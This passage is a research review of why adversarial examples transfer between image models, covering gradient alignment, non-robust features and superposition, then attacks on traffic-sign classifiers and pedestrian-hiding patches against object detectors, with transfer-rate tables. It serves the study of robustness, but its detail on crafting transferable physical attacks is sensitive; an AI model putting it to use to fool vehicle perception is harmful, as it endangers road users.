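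Lowering a surrogate's curvature can also worsen its alignment with the target. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) used surrogates trained on adversarial examples of increasing strength. As the strength increased, the surrogate's loss kept getting smoother but its gradients became less like the target's, and transfer rose at first and then fell. This partly conflicts with Demontis and colleagues' advice to prefer smooth, strongly regularised surrogates. Zhang and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability of transfer that combines smoothness and gradient similarity. The bound uses the lowest similarity anywhere in the data, so it is a worst-case guarantee rather than a forecast for a typical image.

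### Nearly perpendicular gradients

The gradients of large image classifiers have very little in common. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The average cosine similarity between two networks' gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular. A single step along one network's gradient still fooled each of the others on 75% to 93% of the images, while random noise of about the same strength caused errors on 14% to 33%.

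The first-order account may still be consistent with this result, because the perturbations were large. The steps changed pixel values by about 23 levels out of 255 (root mean square). With a cosine of 0.01 to 0.04, the formula implies that such a step should affect the target as much as a white-box step of about 0.2 to 0.9 levels. Liu and colleagues made white-box examples with a gentle optimiser that averaged 1.2 to 1.6 levels, and these researchers were not looking for the smallest change that would work. So a white-box step of less than one level may well be enough for many images.

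A cosine of 0.02 means the similarity between the networks is weak but well above chance. These networks take images with about 150,000 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, with either sign equally likely.

The formula is still unreliable for changes this large. Liu and colleagues illustrated this by altering a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, one along the gradient of the network VGG-16 and the other random, and recording each network's label for every combination. The label changed from "anemone fish" much sooner when they moved backwards along the gradient than when they moved in the random direction, even though moving backwards should have made VGG-16 more confident in the correct label.

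### Decision boundaries that lie close together

In the same slice, the regions where the five networks gave the correct label had almost the same outline. This may also explain transfer, because an image pushed well outside one network's region usually fell outside the others' too. VGG-16's region also had a small hole where the network gave a wrong label, and the other networks had no hole there. An attack that stops in such a hole fools only VGG-16. This may be why the gently optimised examples, with changes of 1.2 to 1.6 levels, fooled the other networks on at most 16% of images.

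In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distances between models' decision boundaries over a whole test set of handwritten digits, which gives stronger evidence than one slice through one photograph. They started from each digit and moved in a straight line until a model changed its answer. In the adversarial direction, a neural network changed its answer after an average distance of 1.64, and a second network's boundary lay about 0.32 from the first network's. Their attacks had a length of 5, more than enough to cross both boundaries.

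The models' boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack, such as the line from one digit to the nearest digit of another class. In most comparisons, the gap between two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either boundary. But the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger for attacks made on a support vector machine, a different type of classifier.

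### Many directions that work

Even if the target's boundary is close, that does not explain why a direction chosen for the surrogate should lead across it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that there are many adversarial directions. If an attack along the gradient overshoots the boundary by a wide margin, a direction only partly aligned with the gradient will also work. They prove that if a perturbation needs only a fraction α of the loss increase that the steepest step would bring, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each achieve it. A quarter of the increase allows up to 16 such directions, and a tenth allows up to 100.

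For two simple networks trained on images of digits, researchers found an average of 44 perpendicular directions in which changing the input fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the target. The directions formed a continuous region. Random combinations of them, with a total length of 5, fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%.

The shared region was much smaller for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image and are the basis of many camera systems. Tests on these networks found 15 directions on average, of which about two transferred. Random combinations of directions still fooled the target 63% of the time. Evidence from colour photographs is more tentative. *PubDef* (2023), a paper on defending against transfer attacks, compared 264 adversarial versions of the same CIFAR-10 image, made on different surrogates. Plots for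 three images showed some sign of a shared low-dimensional region for robustly trained surrogates.

### Features that come from the data

Nearby boundaries and shared directions still need a cause, and the training data is an obvious candidate. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image datasets contain patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. They define a feature f as any number computed from the image. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the feature is useful if

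E[y · f(x)] > 0

which means that on average it points towards the correct label y. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is a non-robust feature.

Suppose the stop signs in a dataset shared a faint texture that no one had noticed. A network trained only for accuracy would likely learn to use the texture because it helps identify the signs. Another network trained on similar images would probably learn to use it too, so an attacker who erased it from a picture would mislead both.

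To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They perturbed each training picture slightly until a standard network gave it a different label, then stored it under that wrong label, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

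| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong label fixed for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.) The bottom row is the most informative. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that relies on visible shapes will learn to call dogs cats and do badly on ordinary pictures. But the network reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned something about real cats from the faint perturbations.

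To connect this to transfer, they trained five network architectures on a mislabelled set made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures make a small sample, but the result fits the idea that transfer occurs when both networks use the same fragile patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations designed not to transfer, and a network could not learn a good classifier from those. Non-robust features may therefore explain the examples that transfer without explaining every adversarial example.

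Tramèr and colleagues showed even more directly how data can create a common weakness, because they used no surrogate. They computed the average 3 and the average 7 from a set of handwritten digits and shifted each test digit towards the average of the other class. People could still read the digits easily, but accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear classifier and from 99% to 43% for a simple neural network. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from almost 100% to 76%.

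The same paper also gives a counterexample in which two models trained on the same data do not share adversarial examples. The models were a linear classifier and a quadratic one, which can also multiply pairs of pixels. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers then marked two central pixels in every image, giving them the same sign in the 7s and opposite signs in the 3s. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit, but only the quadratic model could use it. Small changes could still fool each model, but the changes that fooled one no longer fooled the other.

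The data was artificial, and the paper leaves open whether any real dataset behaves this way. But the paper does show that training models on the same images is not enough for transfer. The models must also rely on the same cues in those images.

### Compressed features

Work from 2025 and 2026 offers an account of what happens inside the networks. It rests on superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has internal dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, condenses each image into 512 numbers before choosing among 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it can't give every class a direction at right angles to all the others. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, then the network's reading of feature j is

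aⱼ + Σ aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

The total interference from unrelated features is usually small because few are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many of them, in whatever combination distorts the reading most.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on an artificial task where they could calculate the best attack exactly. A network received evidence for several classes, passed it through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, and had to name the class with the most evidence. Ordinary gradient attacks closely matched the calculated best attack, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

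They then trained networks from different random starting points and varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. With independent inputs, each network arranged its features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. With a pattern of correlations across all the classes, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way and 98% transferred. In this account, attacks transfer because correlations in the data make different networks arrange their features in the same way.

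These transfer rates come from the artificial task. Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and three other photograph collections, but for these they examined the structure of successful attacks. With ten classes, the attacks followed the predicted pattern of interference closely when the internal layer was very narrow (a correlation of 0.89 with two dimensions) and only weakly when it was wider (0.16 with ten dimensions). The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

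Ilyas and colleagues hold that a perturbation is a pattern that also occurs in natural images and predicts the label there. In the superposition account, it can be a combination of features that never occurs in natural images, and it works only because the network has compressed those features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) applies this account to the mislabelled training set, arguing that the perturbations carry mixtures of useful features from which a new network can learn. The high accuracy in that experiment is consistent with both accounts, so it can't be used to choose between them.

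If one network's internal features are a rotated copy of another's, the angles between features are the same, and so is the best attack on the pixels. But a change made directly to one network's internal values would point in the wrong direction in the other. The image-classifier results in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) also fit well with this rotation argument from Stevinson's paper. Pixel perturbations transferred, while perturbations added to a network's internal layers fooled that network but showed little or no sign of transferring.

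Other theoretical work treats transfer as a problem of generalisation. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds the risk to the target by splitting it into two parts, the risk to the surrogates and a gap that depends on how much the surrogates and targets differ in ways that matter to an attack. "Flat minima" in the title refers to the popular idea that an adversarial example transfers better if the loss stays high all around it. The evidence for this is mixed, according to *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks on defended models.

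### Why a chosen wrong label rarely transfers

Targeted attacks transfer far less often than untargeted ones. When Liu and colleagues made targeted examples using a single surrogate, the surrogate always gave the chosen label, but the other networks gave it for only 0% to 4% of images. Untargeted examples of the same strength fooled those networks on 61% to 95% of images. Increasing the strength by about a third did not help the targeted attack.

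Part of the reason is that, with 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any of the 999 wrong labels, whereas a targeted attack requires one specific wrong label.

The networks also differ much more in the labels they assign beyond the boundary than in where the correct region ends, as in the slices through the anemone-fish photograph. No network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 labels in the slice, so a single step in a fixed direction will rarely reach a label chosen in advance. One-step targeted attacks failed on at least 99% of images, even against the surrogate itself.

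Goodfellow and colleagues reported that different models often make the same mistake, but on ImageNet the agreement is only partial. When one-step examples made on VGG-16 fooled two networks, both gave the same wrong label in 13% to 35% of cases. This is far more than chance, but some of the agreement may arise because networks tend to assign noisy images to a few classes. In another attack on VGG-16, for example, the five networks labelled between 7% and 15% of the altered images "jigsaw puzzle".

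*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that robust and non-robust features are entangled, and used this to make targeted examples that transfer well. Still, an attacker who only wants a stop sign misread should have a much easier task than one who wants it read as a particular speed limit. Hiding attacks on detectors resemble untargeted attacks, because it doesn't matter what the detector reports instead. Appearing attacks are more like targeted ones, because they usually require a particular class.

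### Patches, detectors and road images

The experiments behind these explanations used fairly simple data.

| Explanation | Study | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size, alignment and variance | Demontis and colleagues | Handwritten digits, Android apps |
| Alignment and curvature | Miller and Vosoughi | CIFAR-10 |
| Trade-off between smoothness and alignment | Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) |
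| Matching boundaries | Liu and colleagues | ImageNet |
| Boundary distances, shared directions | Tramèr and colleagues | Handwritten digits, Android apps |
| Non-robust features | Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet |
| Superposition | Stevinson and colleagues | Artificial task for transfer; CIFAR-10 and similar sets for attack structure |

None of these seven studies tested its explanation on road scenes or on an object detector. The closest case in driving is traffic-sign classifiers, which also assign one label to a small image. The explanations based on data should apply to them, but signs are designed to differ in colour and shape, so a sign classifier might rely less on faint textures than a network that tells cats from dogs.

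Adversarial patches are harder to fit into the first-order account. A patch can change a pixel from 40 to 220, while the budgets in most of the classifier experiments are 16 levels or fewer. The exact change in the target's loss is the sum of many small steps from the clean image to the patched one:

Δℓ_t = ∫₀¹ g_t(x + sδ) · δ ds

Here s runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (the full patch), and g_t is the target's gradient at each point along the way. The first-order formula uses the gradient at s = 0 for the entire path. That works if the gradient hardly changes, but Liu and colleagues found that it changes greatly even for perturbations of about 23 levels. The alignment of two detectors on a clean street image may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a patch will transfer. It would be more relevant to measure their alignment on images that contain the patch, counting only the pixels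 inside it.

With object detectors, the surrogate and target may not compute the same quantities. If an attacker crafts a patch to lower YOLO's objectness score, its transfer to DETR depends on how well the gradient of YOLO's objectness aligns with the gradient of DETR's class scores. Each candidate box also has its own gradient, so a patch that aligns well with the gradient of the target's strongest candidate can still fail to hide the object because it doesn't suppress the next strongest.

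## How well do attacks transfer between traffic-sign classifiers?

In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) measured transfer between two traffic-sign classifiers and found rates from 3% to 98%. The 3% rate comes from 180 altered images, and the 98% rate comes from a single printed sign that they chose because it worked well. Several later studies of sign classifiers also selected their examples in some way, so their rates should be interpreted just as cautiously. The widest comparison so far suggests that transfer depends heavily on the target and much less on whether the surrogate has the same kind of architecture.

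### Early attacks on GTSRB classifiers

An early result on traffic signs came from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They trained a target network on 35,000 GTSRB images and then attacked it as an outsider who could see only the label it gave to each image. The outsider started with up to 1,000 other GTSRB images, submitted them to the target and trained a surrogate on the labels that came back. To get more training images, the attacker shifted each existing one slightly:

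x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ f_s(x)_c)

Here c is the label that the target gave to x, f_s(x)_c is the surrogate's score for that label, and the step size λ was 0.1. The step moves x in the direction that changes this score fastest, so the new images show how the target behaves where the surrogate is most sensitive. In each round, the attacker gets the target's labels for the new images, doubles the training set by adding them, and retrains the surrogate.

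After six rounds, the attacker ran the one-step fast gradient sign method on the surrogate. With ε set to 0.3, the surrogates misclassified more than 98% of the altered test images. The target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03%, depending on which of three surrogate architectures the attacker used. The surrogates classified only 60% to 71% of ordinary images correctly. Altered images made with the least accurate surrogate, which started from 500 images, transferred as well as those made with the others or better.

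This was easier than a pure transfer attack because the surrogate was trained on labels produced by the target. By the paper's formula, 1,000 starting images require 1,000 × 2⁶ = 64,000 queries, which is more than the number of images used to train the target. An attacker who can't query a car's classifier that many times has to train the surrogate on labels from another source, which may make the two models less similar.

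Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a target model without querying it. They trained two convolutional networks on GTSRB, both more than 98% accurate. The surrogate was a multi-scale network, which passes features from several layers to its final classifier, and the target was a conventional one. All their attacks were targeted.

The attack started from real traffic signs, well-known logos and "custom signs", which were blank coloured discs with a shape or text that the attack filled in. It optimised each pattern over random changes in brightness, viewing angle and size so that the pattern would still work when printed and filmed. The surrogate model assigned the target label to 54% of the altered traffic signs and 86% of the altered logos.

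| Starting image | Transfer, digital images | White-box, drive-by (average of two signs) | Transfer, drive-by (best single sign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic signs | 7.14% | 92.82% | 96.68% |
| Logos | 14.28% | 52.50% | 32.73% |
| Custom signs | 3.33% | 96.51% | 97.71% |

In the drive-by tests, a car approached each printed sign from about 25 metres away at 16 km/h. The attack success rate is the share of frames with a detected sign in which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. Sitawarin and colleagues then ran the same recordings through the second classifier to measure transfer.

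The digital and drive-by columns differ so much because they measure different things. For custom signs, the digital rate is the share of designs that transferred, which was 6 of 180. For the drive-by tests, the researchers printed only two designs of each kind, chosen because simulated changes in viewing conditions had rarely stopped them from fooling the surrogate. They reported the transfer result for the better of the two. The 97.71% therefore measures how consistently one successful sign worked from frame to frame, and is weak evidence of how likely a new design is to work.

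An attacker without access to the target can't tell in advance which six of the 180 designs will transfer. But in the road test, selecting designs using only the surrogate yielded at least one custom sign that did. Examples that withstand many viewing conditions on the surrogate may therefore transfer better, though two designs are too few to establish this. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that the real-sign attack may also have been easier because it turned one speed limit into another.

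### A patch around the edge of the sign

*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, December 2025) reports a broader test. Its attack, TSEP, puts a thin ring around the edge of a sign and leaves the number or symbol in the middle uncovered. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, and the ring covers less than 10% of the pixels on average. A second neural network generates the ring's pattern. It is trained to lower the classifier's average score for the correct label across random rotations and changes in size, brightness and contrast, with penalties that keep the ring's colour and texture close to those of the sign.

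Four classifiers were trained on TSRD, a Chinese traffic-sign dataset with 58 classes. Three were general-purpose networks (ResNet18, ResNet50 and MobileNetV3), and the fourth was GTSRB-CNN, a multi-scale network that researchers often use in attacks on German signs. All four were between 96.8% and 99.4% accurate on clean images. The attack test used 265 images, five from each of 53 classes, all of which the four networks classified correctly before the attack.

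Over 100 rounds of training, the white-box attack's best success rate was 80% to 92%, depending on the classifier. Ji and colleagues then tested the examples made on each classifier against the others. The highest transfer rate was 74.0%, and rates were high against every classifier except GTSRB-CNN, where examples from the other three had little effect.

The 74.0% is a conditional rate, because the researchers transferred only examples that had already fooled the source model. If the source attack succeeded on 90% of images and 74% of those examples transferred, the attack would have fooled both models on about 67% of all images. The sample was also less varied than its size implies. Ji and colleagues took ten successful examples per class for each source model but had only five photographs per class, so some examples must have come from the same photograph. Katzir and Elovici found that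 transfer depends strongly on the original image, so repeated photographs add less evidence than new ones.

The weak transfer into GTSRB-CNN is harder to explain. The white-box attack fooled it on up to 84% of images, compared with 80% for ResNet50, so it wasn't simply the most robust model. Ji and colleagues suggest that architectural differences are responsible, but GTSRB-CNN and ResNet50 differ equally in both directions, and examples made on GTSRB-CNN transferred well. Gradient alignment doesn't explain the asymmetry either, because the angle between two gradients is also the same in both directions. GTSRB-CNN may take a stronger pattern to fool. Patterns made on it would then be strong enough to fool the other networks, while theirs would be too weak to fool it.

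The researchers also printed examples made on GTSRB-CNN, choosing them because they transferred well. They photographed the prints from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, head-on and from 15 degrees to either side.

| Classifier | Success rate on photographs of printed signs |
|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN (the surrogate) | 78.3% |
| ResNet50 | 51.7% |
| ResNet18 | 46.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 43.3% |

All four classifiers correctly read the photographs of the unaltered signs, so printing and photographing alone did not cause the errors. The attacks kept between 55% and 66% of their white-box success rate on the other networks. However, the signs were small enough to fit on A4 paper, and the longest camera distance was about that at which a pedestrian would read a notice. Even over these short distances, white-box success fell as the camera moved further away.

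### Are the usual test models too easy to fool?

Researchers have tested many attacks on only two small sign classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, each usually trained on the dataset in its name. This makes it hard to tell whether a result comes from the network or the data. Pavlitska and colleagues separated the two by training eight networks on both datasets. These were LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN, the CNN-STN network from the stop-sign example, and five general-purpose networks (ResNet18, EfficientNet-B0, DenseNet-121, MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetv2). A spatial transformer network (STN) has a module that learns to shift, scale or rotate the image before classification. It is unrelated to the attention-based transformers discussed below.

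Pavlitska and colleagues attacked a stop sign and a 30 speed-limit sign with an inconspicuous attack and a visible one. The inconspicuous attack used penalties to keep the noise faint and close to grey, so that it might pass for dirt or graffiti. The visible attack used fewer penalties. In the digital tests, LISA-CNN was the easiest network to fool and gave the chosen wrong label with the highest confidence, while MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetv2 resisted both attacks. The researchers conclude that the three established baselines are considerably more vulnerable than the general-purpose networks.

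This comparison covers only two signs and uses the same attack settings for every network. An attack that fails with one set of settings may succeed with another, so the results show that these particular attacks worked better on the usual baselines than on MobileNetv2, but not that MobileNetv2 is robust.

The researchers also printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. This drive-through test covered only the three baselines. The table gives the share of attacked inputs to which the classifier assigned the attacker's chosen wrong label.

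| Network | Trained on LISA, inconspicuous | Trained on LISA, visible | Trained on GTSRB, inconspicuous | Trained on GTSRB, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.01% | 61.0% | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Changing the training data took the LISA-CNN architecture from complete failure to near-complete resistance against the inconspicuous attack. Pavlitska and colleagues think the models trained on LISA were weaker because LISA is a much smaller dataset. The other extreme results are harder to interpret. The noise that fooled CNN-STN on the digital LISA stop sign was almost invisible, so it may have been lost in printing or filming.

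Like the stop-sign example, these results are white-box and are not evidence of transfer, but they affect how to interpret transfer rates obtained with the usual baselines. In the first-order account, the transferred effect grows with the size of the target's gradient. If small changes easily fool LISA-CNN, even an attack poorly aligned with its gradient may succeed, and a high transfer rate to it may overstate the risk to a more robust network.

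A surrogate's fragility, by contrast, does not by itself improve transfer, because the length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out of the first-order formula. Fragility could even make transfer worse if the attack stops as soon as the surrogate gives the wrong label, because the pattern will still be weak. The transfer rate *from* LISA-CNN to a general-purpose network may therefore be a fairer test than the rate in the opposite direction.

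A classifier's vulnerability to white-box attacks doesn't reliably predict how well attacks transfer to it. Pavlitska and colleagues found GTSRB-CNN easy to attack, but in tests by Ji and colleagues it was the only target that resisted transferred examples. The two studies used different training data and attacks, so their results don't contradict each other. Transfer rates measured only on GTSRB-CNN could be too low for other networks, and rates measured only on LISA-CNN could be too high.

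### From convolutional networks to transformers

A vision transformer, unlike a convolutional network, cuts the image into square patches and uses attention to relate each patch to all the others. On general photographs, this difference seems to limit transfer between the two. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that adversarial examples made on one kind of network do not easily fool the other.

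The attack method may partly explain weak transfer. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) found that ordinary gradient attacks on transformers transferred weakly, and that a transformer with 86 million parameters could be a worse surrogate than one with 5 million. The paper attributes this to the attacks using only the transformer's final output. Transfer improved considerably when the attacks also targeted the class information in its earlier layers.

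Few transfer results of this kind exist for traffic signs, and many studies of sign classifiers do not address transfer. For example, in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025) attacked a single convolutional network with full access to its parameters. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) developed an attack with projected infrared light, but they assume the attacker can read the target's output probabilities while crafting the pattern. High success rates under either condition are not evidence that an attack transfers to other classifiers.

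The most complete transfer matrices come from *Adversarial Wear and Tear* by Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025). They trained five convolutional networks and three transformers on each of two sign datasets. Hybrid has 14 classes and 604 test images, and GTSRB-HQ, a set of high-quality GTSRB images, has 10 classes and 309 test images. On each dataset, they tested how four untargeted attacks transferred between every pair of classifiers in both directions.

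Their own attack, AdvWT, makes a sign look damaged. They trained an image generator on 4,529 pictures of damaged and undamaged signs, so that a list of numbers controls the cracks, fading and dirt it adds. The attack starts with random damage and tries variations of those numbers, keeping whichever lowers the surrogate's confidence most. It increases the damage until the surrogate misclassifies the sign or a limit is reached. It needs the surrogate's output scores but not its gradients. One of the other attacks, RFLA, simulates reflected light on the sign.

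AdvWT succeeded on 84% to nearly 100% of images when crafted and tested on the same model. Its transfer rates ranged from 25% to 72% on Hybrid and from 20% to 49% on GTSRB-HQ. The table below averages the matrices by type of network. Two of the transformers misread 17% of the clean Hybrid images, so the table subtracts the error rates on unaltered signs and gives the added error in percentage points.

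| Attack and dataset | Convolutional to convolutional | Convolutional to transformer | Transformer to convolutional | Transformer to transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWT, Hybrid | 39 | 42 | 38 | 40 |
| AdvWT, GTSRB-HQ | 31 | 22 | 32 | 26 |
| RFLA, Hybrid | 37 | 20 | 29 | 17 |
| RFLA, GTSRB-HQ | 27 | 14 | 25 | 12 |

The results show little sign that adversarial examples transfer worse between the two types of network than within one type. Against transformer targets, transformer surrogates do clearly better than convolutional ones in only one row, by 4 points. Against convolutional targets, convolutional surrogates have a clear advantage only for RFLA on Hybrid. In three of the four rows, transformers are harder to fool with either type of surrogate. RFLA also succeeded less often against transformers when it could use the target itself, fooling them on about 80% of images compared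 with 90% for convolutional networks.

Architecture alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a target is, either. As with LISA-CNN, ResNet-50's vulnerability differed greatly depending on which signs it was trained on. When trained on Hybrid, it was one of the two hardest targets for transferred AdvWT examples, with success rates of 29% to 34%. When trained on GTSRB-HQ, it was the easiest, with rates of 38% to 49%.

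These attacks may also transfer easily between network types because they make large, visible changes. Much of the work on photographs uses faint pixel noise, which depends more on the details of the surrogate. For AdvWT on Hybrid, the choice of surrogate often made hardly any difference. Examples made on five of the seven surrogates fooled ResNet-18 between 24.8% and 25.5% of the time. A likely explanation is that ResNet-18 misreads many heavily damaged signs, whether or not another classifier guided the damage. A control test with random damage of the same strength would show how much the guidance adds.

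In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) tested ordinary sign classifiers as a baseline for a training method meant to make classifiers more robust. They made adversarial examples against GTSRB-CNN with three attacks: simulated patches of natural light, simulated shadows, and a printable patch. They then gave the same examples to two convolutional networks and two transformers trained on clean GTSRB images. The table shows the share of images that each model misclassified.

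| Target | No attack | Natural light | Shadow | Printable patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 4.0% | 24.2% | 38.6% | 49.6% |
| ResNet-34 (convolutional) | 3.9% | 26.2% | 43.3% | 44.7% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 0.5% | 24.4% | 28.9% | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 1.0% | 28.9% | 31.9% | 41.1% |

The transformers misread fewer of the shadow and patch examples than the convolutional networks did, but about as many of the natural-light examples. The lowest error rate under attack, 24%, is still far above the clean error rates, although random shadows or plain stickers would probably cause some of these mistakes too. GTSRB-CNN was the only surrogate, so the experiment can't show whether the transformers did better because they are more robust or because the examples came from a convolutional network. The matrices from Irshad and colleagues suggest that the transformers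 are more robust, since transformer surrogates had no consistent advantage against other transformers.

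## How well do attacks transfer between object detectors of different design?

Patches that hide pedestrians often transfer between detectors of different design, including from one-stage to two-stage detectors and from convolutional networks to transformers. Success rates vary widely between pairs of detectors and between studies. In the broadest comparison on driving images, the choice of target detector explained most of the variation, and it mattered little whether the surrogate came from the same family as the target. In other experiments, the surrogate's family had a strong effect.

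### Eight detectors, each attacked with the others' patches

Cao and colleagues trained hiding patches on eight detectors, using one detector per patch, and tested every patch on all eight. Six were versions of YOLO, including two "tiny" versions with fewer layers, and the other two were SSD and Faster R-CNN. The training images were ordinary photographs from INRIA. In the tests, the researchers pasted the patch onto every person the target detector had found in the clean image.

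Each result is an average over eight datasets other than INRIA, of which one (COCO) contains everyday photographs and seven contain images taken from cars. Every test therefore involved a change of dataset, even when the surrogate and target were the same model. The eight datasets are not fully independent, since two come from KITTI, two from BDD100K and two from the makers of nuScenes. Each dataset also counts equally in the average, so one BDD subset with 194 images has as much weight as nuScenes with 7,804.

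The table shows practical attack success rates (PASR) for T-SEA, the existing attack that Cao and colleagues used as their baseline. PASR is the share of images that contain at least one person whom no predicted box touches. The averages leave out the diagonal.

| Surrogate ↓ / Target → | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
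| YOLOv2 | 67% | 36% | 51% | 23% | 44% | 32% | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| YOLOv3 | 54% | 58% | 63% | 35% | 54% | 46% | 48% | 44% | 49% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 60% | 52% | 80% | 29% | 52% | 41% | 46% | 42% | 46% |
| YOLOv4 | 57% | 36% | 49% | 24% | 40% | 32% | 25% | 33% | 39% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 58% | 48% | 58% | 25% | 51% | 35% | 46% | 40% | 44% |
| YOLOv5 | 50% | 51% | 59% | 25% | 41% | 41% | 41% | 40% | 44% |
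| Faster R-CNN | 41% | 42% | 57% | 33% | 47% | 47% | 43% | 39% | 44% |
| SSD | 62% | 56% | 72% | 36% | 61% | 45% | 47% | 47% | 54% |
| Average | 55% | 46% | 58% | 29% | 48% | 40% | 40% | 39% | |
| Random noise patch | 16% | 17% | 21% | 18% | 23% | 22% | 23% | 18% | |

The target averages vary more (29% to 58%) than the surrogate averages (35% to 54%). Each of the 56 transfer results can be predicted by adding two numbers, one for how easily the target is fooled and one for how well the surrogate's patches work. These predictions account for about 88% of the variation, roughly 64% from the target and 24% from the surrogate. The true share is probably a little lower, because fitting that many numbers would account for about a quarter of the variation even in random data. This leaves little variation to be explained by effects specific to particular pairs.

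The YOLO detectors show no sign of sharing a weakness specific to their design, since patches from other YOLO versions transferred to them no better than patches from other detectors. Against the six YOLO targets, patches from other YOLO versions had an average PASR of 44.5%, compared with 44.6% for patches from Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, and 55.2% for patches from SSD.

Comparing the patches with random noise gives a fairer measure of what the attacks added. Against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3-tiny, the transferred patches beat noise by about 38 percentage points on average, compared with 17 points against Faster R-CNN and 11 against YOLOv4. Whether YOLO patches transfer to Faster R-CNN depends on which YOLO version they were made on. Patches made on YOLOv2 and YOLOv4 beat noise by 2 or 3 points, while those made on YOLOv3 and the two tiny versions beat it by 23 to 25.

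### Why a borrowed patch can beat a home-made one

A patch trained on SSD succeeded against YOLOv4 in 35.7% of images, compared with 23.8% for the patch trained on YOLOv4 itself. YOLOv4-tiny, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN were also each more vulnerable to at least one patch trained on a different detector than to the patch trained on the target itself. These results seem odd because an attacker with full access to the target should have the advantage.

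Much of the SSD patch's lead over YOLOv4's own patch comes from measuring success by PASR. By ordinary attack success rate (ASR), here the share of people without a properly matched box, the lead shrinks to 30.9% against 27.7%. By mean average precision (mAP), YOLOv4's own patch is stronger, lowering the detector's score to 65.4 compared with 68.1 for the SSD patch. T-SEA trains its patches to lower confidence scores, not to raise PASR. The YOLOv4 patch seems to damage the boxes more overall, but more often leaves some box touching each person.

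The change from INRIA photographs to street scenes may also contribute, because white-box access helps an attacker fit a patch to the surrogate's response to the original images, and some of that advantage can disappear on new ones. Whatever the cause, the white-box rates on the diagonal are not an upper limit on transfer in this experiment. Some classifier studies normalise transfer by dividing by the white-box rate, but dividing the SSD patch's success rate by YOLOv4's white-box rate would give a meaningless 150%.

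### Newer detectors

Cao and colleagues also tested the patches on three detectors newer than all eight surrogates: YOLOv8, YOLO11 and RT-DETRv2, a real-time transformer detector.

| Target | Average PASR of T-SEA patches | Range over the eight surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 34% | 30% to 39% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 39% | 32% to 44% |
| YOLO11 | 44% | 40% to 48% |

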